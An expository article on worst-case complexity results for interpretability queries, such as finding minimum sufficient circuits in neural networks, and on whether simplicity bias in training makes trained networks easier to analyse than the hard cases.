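# Worst-case hardness of interpretability and the structure of trained neural networks

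## What a worst-case hardness result says about a neural network

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Since about 2020, computer scientists have also studied that task using computational complexity theory, the branch of mathematics concerned with how much time a problem takes to solve by any method. They have proved that for many natural questions about a network's inner workings, such as which is the smallest group of neurons that produces a given behaviour, no efficient method gives the right answer for every network, unless a widely believed conjecture is false. It is much less clear what follows for the networks people use, because the proofs rely on networks designed for the purpose, while the networks in use come from training on data.

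### Neurons, training and circuits

A neural network is a function built from layers of many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results together with a constant called its bias, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A network with this plain layered structure is called a multilayer perceptron. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, contain blocks of the same kind. Proofs often use an even simpler neuron, which outputs 1 (on) if its total reaches a threshold and 0 (off) otherwise.

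The weights of a modern neural network are set by training, not by hand. Training starts from random weights and runs the network on examples. Gradient descent calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design this process but in almost all cases do not understand the resulting mechanisms. They mention a small transformer that learned modular addition, which is like adding numbers on a clock face. Instead of adding and carrying as a person would, it learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers recognised only afterwards.

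Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover such mechanisms well enough to predict or control what a network does. Much of it involves looking for circuits, which are subsets of a network's neurons or other components, together with the connections among them. For transformers, *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes this as a search for a minimal subgraph of the model's computation, given a task and a measure of performance. The theorems mostly take the single neuron as the unit, which is a simplification because single neurons in trained networks often respond to several unrelated features.

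A circuit is *sufficient* if it gives the same output as the whole network when all neurons outside it are removed, meaning that they contribute zero. The whole network is trivially sufficient, so the interesting circuits are the small ones. A sufficient circuit is *minimal* if removing any more of it would change the output, and *minimum* if the network contains no smaller sufficient circuit. Every minimum circuit is minimal, but a minimal circuit can be larger than a minimum one, and much of the complexity theory depends on this difference.

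### Posing a query as a computational problem

An interpretability query becomes a mathematical problem once someone specifies its input and required output exactly. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) does this for many queries. In one of the simplest, the input is a network M with all its weights and biases, an input x and a number u, and the task is to return a circuit C of at most u neurons such that C(x) = M(x), or report that there is none. This query is *local* because the circuit has to match the network only on the given input x. The *global* version requires a match on every possible input.

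Theorists usually study the yes/no question of whether there is such a circuit with at most u neurons. Finding the minimum circuit is at least as hard as answering this question, because anyone who could find it could count its neurons and compare the count with u.

In this theory, a method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. For a network of n neurons, a method that takes n² steps is efficient, but one that takes 2ⁿ steps is not. At n = 100, the first takes 10,000 steps and the second about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The class P contains the yes/no problems that have an efficient method. The class NP contains those where a "yes" comes with evidence that one can check efficiently. The local query above is in NP because a circuit of u neurons is itself the evidence, and one can check it by counting its neurons and running it once on x.

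A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be efficiently translated into it. An efficient method for any one NP-hard problem would therefore solve every problem in NP efficiently, and P would equal NP. An NP-hard problem that is itself in NP is called NP-complete. Having many candidate solutions does not make a problem NP-hard. Adolfi and colleagues give the example of finding the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects all the points of a network. There are exponentially many possible sets, but a fast method can find the best one by using the problem's structure.

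Hardness results depend on the conjecture that P and NP differ. The conjecture was still open in late November 2026, when Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported talk of unpublished results but described a solution only as a possibility. Anthropic and OpenAI have each posted a claimed proof of a related statement, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns how many arithmetic operations it takes to compute polynomials. According to the Ukrainian news report *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* (РБК-Україна), both proofs still need independent checking, and researchers warn against taking them for a solution of P versus NP.

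### From Set Cover to the minimum sufficient circuit

A *reduction* shows that a new problem is hard by translating instances of an old hard problem into instances of the new one. The translation must go in this direction so that anyone with a fast method for the new problem could solve the old one by translating it and applying the method.

Set Cover is a classic NP-complete problem. Given some elements and a collection of sets containing them, the task is to pick as few sets as possible that together include every element. For example, the elements could be 1 to 4 and the sets A = {1,2}, B = {3,4}, C = {1,3}, D = {2} and E = {4}. A and B together cover every element, and no single set does, so the smallest cover has two sets.

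The translation turns these sets into a network of on/off neurons in four layers. Every connection has weight 1.

| Layer | Number of neurons | A neuron switches on when |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | the input is 1 |
| Sets | 5 (A to E) | the input neuron is on |
| Elements | 4 (1 to 4) | at least one set containing the element is on |
| Output | 1 | all four element neurons are on |

The network has 11 neurons. With input 1, every neuron switches on and the network outputs 1. With input 0, every neuron stays off and it outputs 0.

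The minimum sufficient circuit is the smallest circuit that still outputs 1 on input 1. Every sufficient circuit must include the output neuron and the input neuron, without which nothing switches on. It must also include all four element neurons, because the output neuron has a threshold of 4 and receives at most 1 from each. These six neurons are required, so only the five set neurons are optional. An element neuron switches on exactly when the circuit keeps at least one set containing that element, so a choice of set neurons works if and only if the corresponding sets form a cover. The smallest cover is A and B, so the minimum sufficient circuit has 6 + 2 = 8 neurons.

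The same construction works for any instance of Set Cover in which every element lies in some set, which is quick to check. With s sets and m elements, the network has s + m + 2 neurons, and it contains a sufficient circuit of at most k + m + 2 neurons exactly when k sets are enough to cover every element. Writing down the network takes little longer than writing down the sets. A fast method for finding minimum sufficient circuits that works on every network would therefore give a fast method for Set Cover, and so for every problem in NP. The network has only two possible inputs, and any circuit that outputs 1 on input 1 also outputs 0 on input 0, so the argument covers both the local and the global query.

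This example shows the difference between minimal and minimum. Suppose an analyst tries deleting one neuron at a time and keeps each deletion that leaves the output unchanged. Set A can go, because C still covers 1 and D still covers 2. Then B can go, because C covers 3 and E covers 4. That leaves C, D, E and the six fixed neurons, nine in all. Nothing more can go, because removing C would uncover elements 1 and 3, removing D would uncover 2, and removing E would uncover 4. The circuit is now minimal but one neuron larger than the minimum, and the analyst can't discover this by trying more single deletions.

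The circuit found depends on the order in which the set neurons are tried. Of the 32 possible choices of set neurons, 13 give a sufficient circuit. Four of those are minimal, one with eight neurons and three with nine. The five set neurons can be tried in 120 orders, of which 56 end at the eight-neuron circuit and 64 at a nine-neuron one. It is easy to check all 32 choices, but a hundred sets would give 2¹⁰⁰, and the theorem rules out a method that is both fast and always right.

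Even the guarantee of reaching a minimal circuit depends on this network's weights all being positive, so that putting a neuron back never switches another one off. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that one-at-a-time deletion ends at a minimal circuit if adding components to a faithful circuit always leaves it faithful. In their toy example where this condition fails, the network outputs x₂, and three of its components compute x₂, x₁ and x₁ again. A circuit of these three combines them by exclusive or, so the two copies of x₁ cancel. Removing any one component breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of x₁ together leaves it intact. One-at-a-time deletion therefore stops at three components, although the one computing x₂ is enough.

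Adolfi and colleagues use ReLU neurons and start from a different classic problem, Clique, which is to decide whether a graph contains k points that are all joined to one another. Their network has one neuron per point and one per link. A link neuron is active only if both its endpoints are, and the output neuron is active only if at least k(k − 1)/2 link neurons are. The circuit may have at most k + k(k − 1)/2 + 2 neurons, which is just enough for k points and every possible link among them. A circuit within this limit therefore exists only if the graph contains k such points.

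They also give a reduction from Vertex Cover, the special case of Set Cover in which every element is in exactly two sets. This is the closest published result to the example above. The proof is slightly more delicate because a ReLU "or" needs extra layers of "not" neurons, which fire when their inputs are removed. It therefore works only if every neuron in a circuit must lie on a path from the input to the output.

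### All inputs at once, and quantities that stay small

A network with one input bit has two possible inputs, so checking a circuit globally means running it twice. With 100 input bits it would mean 2¹⁰⁰ runs. One bad input is enough to refute a proposed circuit, but in general there is no known short piece of evidence that a circuit is right on all of them. The global query has the form "there exists a circuit such that, for all inputs, circuit and network agree", or in symbols

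∃C ⊆ M ∀x : C(x) = M(x).

Problems of this "exists, then for all" form make up the class Σp2. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, describe it as NP with access to an oracle that answers any NP question in a single step. Theorists believe that Σp2 is strictly larger than NP. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the global minimum-circuit query is among the hardest problems in Σp2, while the local one is NP-complete. An analyst can therefore efficiently translate the local query into a problem for a SAT solver, a mature type of program that often works well on logical problems of this kind. If Σp2 is strictly larger than NP, no such efficient translation exists for the global query.

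The proof for the global query starts from logical formulas that are always true, such as "it is raining, or it is not raining, or it is raining and cold". The problem is to decide whether some k of the conditions, joined by "or", would still be true in every case. In this example, two are enough, because "it is raining" and "it is not raining" already cover every case. The corresponding network has a pair of neurons for each condition, and a circuit is sufficient if, on every input, at least one of the conditions it keeps is true.

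Ordinary models can also need more information to keep their decisions on all inputs than on a sample. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, studied a digit classifier that reads an image as 16 blocks, each with four possible values, and calculated how many blocks it needs to keep all its decisions. On 510 held-out inputs, 11 blocks were enough, but over all 4¹⁶ combinations (about 4.3 billion) it needed 15. This is only an analogy for circuits in a neural network, because the classifier was a decision tree and the question was about its inputs. Simas could find the answer for all combinations without running each one because a tree divides the inputs into boxes with one prediction each. For a system given as a compact logical circuit, even checking whether one input variable can be ignored without changing any decision is hard in the worst case.

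*Parameterized complexity* gives a finer picture by identifying which quantity makes a problem hard. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if its running time is at most f(k) · nᶜ, where n is the size of the input, c is a constant and k is a quantity one hopes will stay small. The function f may grow very quickly. If an analyst suspects ten neurons and wants to know whether removing any combination of them would change the output on a given input, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to test, however large the rest of the network is. By contrast, a search for a sufficient circuit of ten neurons in a network of a thousand has about 2.6 × 10²³ candidates, and that number rises steeply with the size of the network.

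Nobody expects an algorithm for a W[1]-hard problem to do fundamentally better than this second kind of search. That expectation rests on a separate conjecture, FPT ≠ W[1]. Clique is W[1]-hard in the size of the clique, k. The Clique network always has four layers, and the size of the circuit sought depends only on k, so the minimum-circuit query stays hard even for shallow networks and small circuits.

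### What the theorem leaves open

These results all rule out an efficient method that works for all networks. Someone with a network to explain wants a method that works for the networks training produces. A method could fail on every network built from a Set Cover problem and still succeed on every image classifier and language model in use.

The theorem also does not show that any single network is hard. The 11-neuron example is an instance of a hard problem, but it is easy to solve. Hardness here describes how the work grows with network size across an unlimited family of networks, and most networks in that family may still be easy. Applying the result to trained networks would require knowing how often the hard cases occur among them, which is a question of average-case complexity.

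Other NP-hard problems give some grounds for optimism. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes one from training: even for a network with only two hidden neurons and one output neuron, it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights fit a given set of examples. The paper notes that this does not make every training problem met in practice hard. The comparison with interpretability is loose, though, because an engineer who cannot fit the data with two hidden neurons can add more, while an analyst has to work with the network as given.

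Hadad and colleagues offer a closer parallel. They translate the search for a minimum circuit into minimum hitting set, an NP-complete problem that modern solvers often handle well in practice. In the Set Cover network, each element defines a group of set neurons, at least one of which must stay: A or C, A or D, B or C, B or E. The smallest choice that includes a neuron from every group is again A and B. The translation requires that a faithful circuit always stay faithful when enlarged. Someone also has to find the groups first, which may be most of the work in a large network.

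Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have internal structure that makes these queries easier to answer, but they think the evidence so far is against it. They defend worst-case analysis by arguing that too little is known about trained networks to justify a more optimistic assumption. This is a reasonable starting point, but it leaves open whether trained networks have such structure.

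Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three things that can each be simple or complex: the function a network computes, the wiring that computes it, and the query someone asks about the network.

The networks in the Set Cover and Clique examples both copy their one input bit to the output, and the network built from always-true formulas outputs 1 for every input. These functions are so simple that they cannot be what makes queries about the networks hard. An input neuron joined directly to an output neuron would also copy the bit, and its minimum circuit is obvious.

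The difference is in the wiring. In the 11-neuron network, the sets overlap, so several combinations of neurons can produce the same output and the analyst has to find the smallest. If no two sets shared an element, the network would still copy the same bit, but every set would be needed, so there would be nothing to search for.

How hard a model is to explain depends as much on the query as on the type of model. Barceló and colleagues compared a perceptron, which is a network without hidden layers, with a free binary decision diagram, a generalisation of the decision tree, and found that neither is easier to explain for every query. Finding the smallest set of input values that fixes the output is easy for perceptrons but NP-complete for decision diagrams. Counting how many ways of filling in the remaining inputs lead to a "yes", when some inputs are fixed, is easy for decision diagrams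 but #P-complete (the counting counterpart of NP-complete) for perceptrons.

A small change to the query can also remove the hardness without changing the network. Adolfi and colleagues show that one can quickly find a *quasi-minimal* circuit, meaning a sufficient circuit with at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it. The search puts the neurons in any order and considers deleting them from the front. The output is right with none deleted and wrong with all deleted, so at some point a single deletion must change it from right to wrong. Repeated halving finds such a deletion. In the Set Cover network, with the set neurons first and in alphabetical order, it is the deletion of C. The circuit with C, D and E works, but it fails without C. The search takes at most four tests for 11 neurons. In exchange for this speed, the circuit it returns may contain any number of neurons that do nothing.

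So evidence that training favours simple functions is not yet relevant to any of these queries, because a network that computes a simple function can have wiring like that of the Set Cover network. Evidence of simple wiring is more relevant, but it still has to be matched to a particular query.

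## The case that the hardness results carry over to trained networks

Adolfi and colleagues make the fullest case that worst-case hardness matters for trained networks, though they do not claim to have proved it. Their evidence is the number of queries that turn out to be hard, together with experiments on trained networks, where the results are largely what one would expect if the queries were hard for those networks too.

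### The main queries

Besides finding a small sufficient circuit, an analyst may want to stop a behaviour. They may then look for a few neurons whose removal changes the output (*ablation*), or a few that change it when held at a fixed value (*clamping*). Setting a removed neuron to zero is somewhat arbitrary, so many researchers prefer *patching*, in which they run the network on one input but give some neurons the activations they had on another. Adolfi and colleagues classify these queries and several others for multilayer perceptrons.

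| Query | What the analyst asks | Local version | Global version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | Which u or fewer neurons reproduce the output on their own? | NP-complete | Σp2-complete |
| Ablation | Which u or fewer neurons change the output when removed? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σp2 |
| Clamping | Which u or fewer neurons change the output when held at a given value? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σp2 |
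| Patching | Which u or fewer neurons, with their activations from input y, give the output for y on other inputs? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σp2 |
| Necessary circuit | Which u or fewer hidden neurons include at least one from every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard, in Σp2 | NP-hard, in Σp2 |
| Robustness | Does the output survive the removal of any u or fewer neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, in Πp2 |
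| Quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | Which circuit, of any size, is sufficient and has a known neuron that breaks it? | in P | open |

"NP-hard, in Σp2" means that the problem's exact difficulty is unknown but lies between those two levels. The class coNP is NP with "yes" and "no" swapped, so a "no" comes with evidence that one can check efficiently. For robustness, the evidence is a set of neurons whose removal changes the output. Πp2 relates to Σp2 in the same way that coNP relates to NP.

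The proof for ablation derives the difficulty from Dominating Set, the problem of choosing as few points of a graph as possible so that every other point is joined to a chosen one. For each point, the network has an input neuron and an "and" neuron, which is on only if the input neurons for that point and all its neighbours are on. A layer of "not" neurons connects the "and" neurons to the output neuron, which is on only if every "and" neuron is off. When all the inputs are on, the output is therefore off. To switch it on, an analyst has to take away at least one input from every "and" neuron, and removing the input neurons of a smallest dominating set does this with the fewest removals. For five points in a row, the network has 16 neurons, and switching the output on takes at least two removals, such as the second and fourth input neurons.

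If a network had many minimal circuits, a search might find one by luck, but counting the minimal circuits for a given input is also hard (#P-complete). One popular query is easy. To find the neurons that respond strongly to every input in one set and weakly to every input in another, an analyst only has to run the network on both sets and check each neuron's responses.

### Depth, weights and approximate answers

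The hard cases don't require deep networks or finely tuned weights. The Clique network from the previous section has four layers, and only the two hidden ones are large. Its non-zero weights can all be 1 because the graph determines only which neurons are connected, not how strongly. A graph of 1,000 points contains ten that are all joined to one another exactly when its network has a sufficient circuit of at most 57 neurons. The clamping problem is hard even with a single hidden layer.

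Adolfi and colleagues conclude that finding a small sufficient circuit stays W[1]-hard even when the depth, the largest weight, the largest bias, the numbers of input and output neurons and the size of the circuit are all small at once. If the depth and the width of the layers are both small, the whole network is small and an analyst can try every circuit, but this does not help with a large model. These results cover only the quantities listed here. As Adolfi and colleagues note, any other feature of the problem could serve as a parameter, and one of them might be small in trained networks.

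Finding an approximate answer is also hard for ablation, clamping and necessary circuits. The paper shows that, unless P = NP or FPT = W[1], no efficient method is guaranteed to find a set within any fixed factor of the smallest one's size, whether that factor is ten or a thousand.

The result for sufficient circuits is weaker. It excludes a polynomial-time approximation scheme, meaning a family of efficient methods that can come within any chosen percentage of the minimum, however small. It does not exclude an efficient method that always stays within a factor of two. The proof builds its networks from Vertex Cover graphs. If every point of the graph has a link, the whole network is less than twice as large as its minimum circuit, because most of the neurons are indispensable. Interpretability researchers usually hope for a circuit that is a small fraction of the network, and the theorem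 gives little information about how close an efficient method could come to the minimum in that case.

All these guarantees concern the size of the answer and still require the output to match exactly. Practical methods usually accept a small difference in the output. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether allowing this difference makes the queries easier.

They also consider three kinds of method that sometimes fail. The first makes random choices and is right with high probability on every network. The second is always right but occasionally takes too long, and the third is wrong on a small number of networks. They argue in a short proof sketch that, under widely believed conjectures, none of these is possible for their hard queries. In the first two, the chance lies in how the method runs, not in which network it receives, so ruling them out does not show that the queries are hard for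 most networks of any kind.

### Queries about inputs

Theorists had already found a similar pattern in *explainability*, which asks which parts of an input account for a decision. Barceló and colleagues found multilayer perceptrons harder to explain than both perceptrons and free binary decision diagrams. Another of their results suggests that shallow networks are easier to explain than deep ones. But Adolfi and colleagues show that finding the smallest set of input values that fixes the output is NP-hard even with one hidden layer.

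More recent papers extend the approach to other kinds of model. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) covers models that combine several simpler ones, and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) covers models that add up separate contributions. Such work compares classes of models by their hardest members, so it raises the same question as the circuit results about whether the hardness carries over to trained models.

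A result by Simas suggests that the queries may not become easier if only realistic inputs count. When every combination of input values is possible, exactly one smallest set of inputs preserves a system's decisions, so an auditor doesn't have to choose between alternatives. That set consists of the inputs that can change a decision while all the others stay the same.

When some combinations never occur, there can be several such sets. For example, if two sensors always agree, an auditor can drop either one but not necessarily both. For systems described by logical circuits, finding a preserving set within a size limit is then Σp2-complete. Restricting the inputs can therefore make a query harder. Simas proves this for inputs, but the proof does not show whether the same happens with circuits inside a network.

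### Worst-case analysis as a default

Adolfi and colleagues argue for worst-case analysis on the grounds that too little is known about trained networks to assume anything better. This argument works well for their positive results. The search for a quasi-minimal circuit is fast on every network, including trained ones.

Hardness doesn't carry over in this way, and ignorance about trained networks is not a reason to expect them to be hard or easy to interpret. Computer caches show how misleading the worst case can be. A cache holds a limited number of pages in fast memory and needs a rule for which page to drop when it is full. For every deterministic rule, some sequence of requests makes the cache miss every time, so all the rules look equally useless by this measure. In practice, dropping the page that has gone unused for longest works better than dropping the one that arrived first, because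 real programs do not request pages in the worst possible order.

The paper also says that experiments suggest worst-case analysis "captures a lower bound on real-world complexity". Taken literally, this is backwards. The worst case gives an upper bound, because a query restricted to trained networks cannot be harder than the same query over all networks. The claim makes more sense if it means that real models are more complicated than the multilayer perceptrons in the proofs. The paper also concludes that its results bear on neuron-level circuit discovery in transformers, because transformers contain multilayer perceptrons. That is reasonable, but it again concerns the hardest possible transformers, which training may never produce.

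### ACDC and quasi-minimal circuits

The evidence about trained networks comes from experiments on circuit discovery. Researchers have reported circuits that fail to reproduce the network's behaviour, circuits with unnecessary parts, and results that vary widely between tasks and settings.

Adolfi and colleagues illustrate this with ACDC, an automated circuit discovery method that Conmy and colleagues proposed in 2023. ACDC goes through a network's components one at a time and removes a component if doing so changes the network's behaviour only a little. It runs in polynomial time, so it cannot solve an NP-hard query on every network unless P = NP. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that ACDC is instead well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. These can include many superfluous parts, which would explain why the circuits ACDC finds are often informative but larger than necessary.

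This is a plausible account of ACDC, but the theorems support it less than they seem to. ACDC looks for a minimal circuit, meaning one from which nothing more can be removed, rather than the smallest circuit. Finding a minimal circuit is known to be NP-hard only if the circuit must also stay within a size limit. The paper lists the problem without that limit as open.

An analyst can also easily do better than a quasi-minimal circuit by repeating the sweep through the network until a complete pass removes nothing. With n neurons, this takes at most roughly n² tests, and removing any one of the remaining neurons then breaks the circuit. The result may still not be minimal, as in the exclusive-or example from Hadad and colleagues. So hardness could explain why a circuit contains groups of components that can only be removed together, but not why it would contain many components that could each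 be removed individually.

Failures on new inputs can also occur without computational hardness. Suppose a circuit is right on all 1,000 inputs an analyst tests but fails on another. The analyst answered the local query correctly but needed an answer to the global one. Adolfi and colleagues attribute such failures partly to the difference in difficulty between the two queries, which may well be why analysts settle for testing a sample. But a faster search over the same 1,000 inputs would not have prevented the failure.

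Unstable search results may even be evidence against the hardness results carrying over to trained networks. When a network has several minimal circuits, as in the 11-neuron example, the result of a search can depend on the order of the deletions. The paper says this kind of redundancy could make circuits easier to find, though it would also leave several competing explanations for one behaviour.

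### What a failed search shows

When a heuristic fails on a network, the network may be hard, or the heuristic may be unsuited to it. One-at-a-time deletion often misses the minimum circuit even in the 11-neuron network, where it is easy to find by checking every combination. *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis*, a review article in *Communications of the ACM*, notes that for almost any two algorithms, each performs better than the other on some inputs.

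*An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (Hemaspaandra and Williams, 2012) describes a more striking case. A pigeonhole formula states that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing a hole. This is obviously false, but the proof system behind most SAT solvers needs exponentially long proofs to refute such formulas, and modern solvers can struggle with them too. Solvers do much better with techniques that exploit the pigeons' interchangeability, so the difficulty comes from the method rather than the formulas themselves.

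Adolfi and colleagues claim that the evidence to date "speaks against" a helpful structure in trained networks. They cite no separate evidence at that point, so the claim seems to rest on the same disappointing experiments. Those experiments do count against the possibility that trained networks are easy enough for almost any reasonable search to succeed. But they are weak evidence against structure that a method would have to be designed to use. A better test would be to run exact methods on trained networks of increasing size and measure how fast the running time grows.

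### How often an efficient heuristic must fail

Adolfi and colleagues also appeal to a theoretical limit on heuristics, which they say people often underestimate. They cite the survey by Hemaspaandra and Williams, whose central theorem is that, unless P = NP, no efficient deterministic method for an NP-hard problem can keep the number of n-bit inputs it gets wrong within a polynomial bound in n. At n = 100, for example, a bound of n³ would allow a million errors among the 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs.

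Suppose such a method existed. One could then solve the problem by running the method and reversing its answer whenever the instance is on the list of errors. The only remaining difficulty would be looking up the instance in that list, which is *sparse*, meaning that it contains only polynomially many strings of each length. Ogiwara and Watanabe proved in 1991 that if such look-ups are enough to solve an NP-hard problem, then P = NP.

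Later results allow for more errors. Even a method that makes 2^((log n)^c) errors, for some constant c, would have consequences that theorists consider very unlikely, including that every problem in NP could be solved in almost polynomial time. A similar result covers error counts that grow more slowly than 2^(n^ε) for every ε > 0.

So the errors have to be numerous, but they can still be a tiny share of all instances. Hemaspaandra and Williams show this by padding, which means adding m² + 2 ones to the end of each m-bit instance of an NP-complete problem. The new problem is still NP-complete, because adding the ones takes little time and any string without the right ending is an obvious "no". For m = 1,000, the padded strings have 1,001,002 bits. A method that always answers "no" is wrong on at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length. That is far more than the theorem's minimum, but less than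 one string in 2 to the power of a million.

The theorem also bounds the number of errors without specifying which networks they occur on. A network with a million 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 million possible settings. One training program, run on one dataset with a 64-bit random seed, can reach at most 2⁶⁴ of them. An efficient method could make as many errors as the theorem implies and still be right on all of these trained networks, or it could be wrong on all of them.

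To predict how well a heuristic will do on trained networks, we need its probability of error on a network drawn from those that training produces. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2006) defines a heuristic's error this way, relative to a stated distribution of instances. Adolfi and colleagues have no result of this kind, but they suggest that studying learned weights could be a step toward one.

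Adolfi and colleagues cite a survey by Hemaspaandra and Williams for the limits of heuristics, but the last part of that survey is about heuristics that fail often in theory and work well in practice. SAT solvers need exponential time on certain random formulas, so under a polynomial time limit they would fail to solve a large share of those. Yet they solve many industrial formulas, and engineers used them to help validate parts of Intel's Core i7 processor. One possible reason for this success is that many industrial formulas have a small *backdoor*, a set of variables that make the rest of the formula easy once they have values, while random formulas typically have only large ones.

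A class of instances can be a small share of all instances and still be hard. Hemaspaandra and Williams point out that many industrial formulas are highly repetitive, so a short description can generate a very long formula. Formulas with extremely short descriptions are a vanishing share of all formulas, yet a method that solved all of them in only slightly more than polynomial time would imply that the complexity classes EXP and NEXP are equal, which most theorists believe is false. Trained networks are loosely comparable, because each is generated by a training program, a dataset and a random seed, though the dataset may be enormous. The comparison suggests that a compact origin would not make circuit queries easy unless training also affected the wiring in some more specific way.

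## The argument that training finds simple functions

Training could avoid the hard cases if it strongly favoured simple solutions. A Set Cover problem with 100 sets and 100 elements has 10,000 possible memberships, and if these follow no pattern, describing a network constructed from the problem takes about 10,000 bits. If every extra bit halved the chance that training produces a given network, a network that needed 1,000 more bits than another that fits the data equally well would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely to appear. Trained networks would then almost never contain a hard Set Cover problem unless the data required it.

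The evidence for such a *simplicity bias* comes mostly from research on why networks with far more weights than training examples still do well on new examples. That research mostly measures the simplicity of the function a network computes, so the argument also requires that networks computing simple functions have wiring that is easy to analyse.

### Random networks and short programs

The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(f) of a function f is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f on some fixed universal computer. A function with seven on/off inputs and one on/off output can be written as a string of 2⁷ = 128 bits, one for each combination of inputs, listed in a fixed order. A short program can print the string if it repeats 01 throughout, but a typical random string has no description much shorter than itself. No algorithm can compute K(f) in general, so experimenters use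 substitutes such as Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low when a string largely repeats earlier pieces of itself.

The *parameter-function map* maps each setting θ of a network's weights and biases to the function the network computes. Many settings lead to the same function. If someone picks θ at random, the probability P(f) of getting the function f depends on how many settings compute it.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, estimated these probabilities for a network with seven on/off inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one output. There are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions, so if all were equally likely, even a huge sample would almost certainly never contain the same function twice. In samples of up to 10¹⁰ random settings, some functions came up again and again,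 and all the frequent ones had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The results were consistent with a bound from algorithmic information theory,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b),

where K̃(f) is the approximate complexity and the constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. The r-th most frequent function had a probability of about 1/(89r). Extended to all 2¹²⁸ functions, this curve covers about 39 orders of magnitude, although a sample of 10¹⁰ can show only about ten of them.

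The bound implies that any strong bias must favour simple functions, but it doesn't explain why a bias exists. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy*, prove that one exists in a simple case, a perceptron with random weights and no bias term. With n on/off inputs, the number of input combinations for which it outputs 1 is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. For n = 7, the function that always outputs 0 therefore has a probability of 1/128. The seven functions that output 1 for exactly one combination share another 1/128. Many more functions output 1 for about half of the combinations, so each of those has a much lower probability on average. Adding ReLU layers strengthens the bias towards functions that give the same output for most combinations, at least in the limit of infinitely wide layers.

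All of this concerns random networks. To apply it to trained ones, Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that gradient descent is roughly equally likely to reach any of the parameter settings that fit the training data.

### Weakening the bias

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, varied the strength of the bias towards simple functions to test how it affects trained networks. They used a ten-layer network with 40 neurons per layer and replaced the ReLU with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. They drew the initial weights from a bell curve with standard deviation σ_w. Raising σ_w from 1 to 8 weakens the bias in tanh networks but has little effect in ReLU networks.

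They trained the network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until it got all of them right, then tested it on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that chose among them at random would do no better than chance on the test half.

When the target function was simple, the networks with σ_w = 1 made far fewer errors than those with σ_w = 8. The strongly biased networks typically learned functions simpler than the target, and the weakly biased ones typically learned functions more complex than it. Both did badly on very complex targets.

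This is because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, while at σ_w = 1 the probability of each one falls roughly as 2⁻ᴷ. The two effects cancel, so a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. At σ_w = 8, each of the simplest functions is still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but there are so few of them that random networks mostly compute complex functions. A similar problem could arise with wiring. Even if training were much more likely to produce a given tidy network than any particular untidy one, it could still usually produce an untidy one if there were enough of them.

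Mingard and colleagues also predicted how complex the trained networks' functions would be. They combined the probabilities from random networks with a measure of how well functions of each complexity fit the data. The prediction was close, which supports the assumption about gradient descent for this small system. Image classifiers trained on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets also generalised worse as σ_w rose, but the classifiers were too large for the full calculation. Mingard and colleagues expect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from other biases, which the training method introduces.

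### Simplicity in language models

Studies of transformers often measure simplicity by *average sensitivity*, the average change in the output when one input token (a word or piece of a word) changes. This and similar measures provide a good deal of evidence for a bias toward simple functions. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reviews experiments in which transformers favoured simple functions more strongly than LSTMs, an older kind of network for text, did. In other experiments, models similar to BERT learned simple functions first, and large pretrained models tended to rely on shortcuts in simple reasoning tasks. According to *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026), the outputs of GPT-2, Gemma and RoBERTa depend on a small subset of their inputs, although average sensitivity does not fully explain this.

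The bias can also hinder learning. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes a finding that transformers favour simple functions so strongly that they fail to learn from some specially constructed noisy datasets.

A function can have a short program and still be highly sensitive. The parity function, which outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, takes one line of code, but changing any single input changes the output, so it is as sensitive as a function can be. Transformers struggle to learn it, so their bias cannot simply be a preference for low Kolmogorov complexity. A preference for functions that depend on few inputs may make it easier to find which parts of a prompt led to an answer, but the neurons responsible may still be hard to find.

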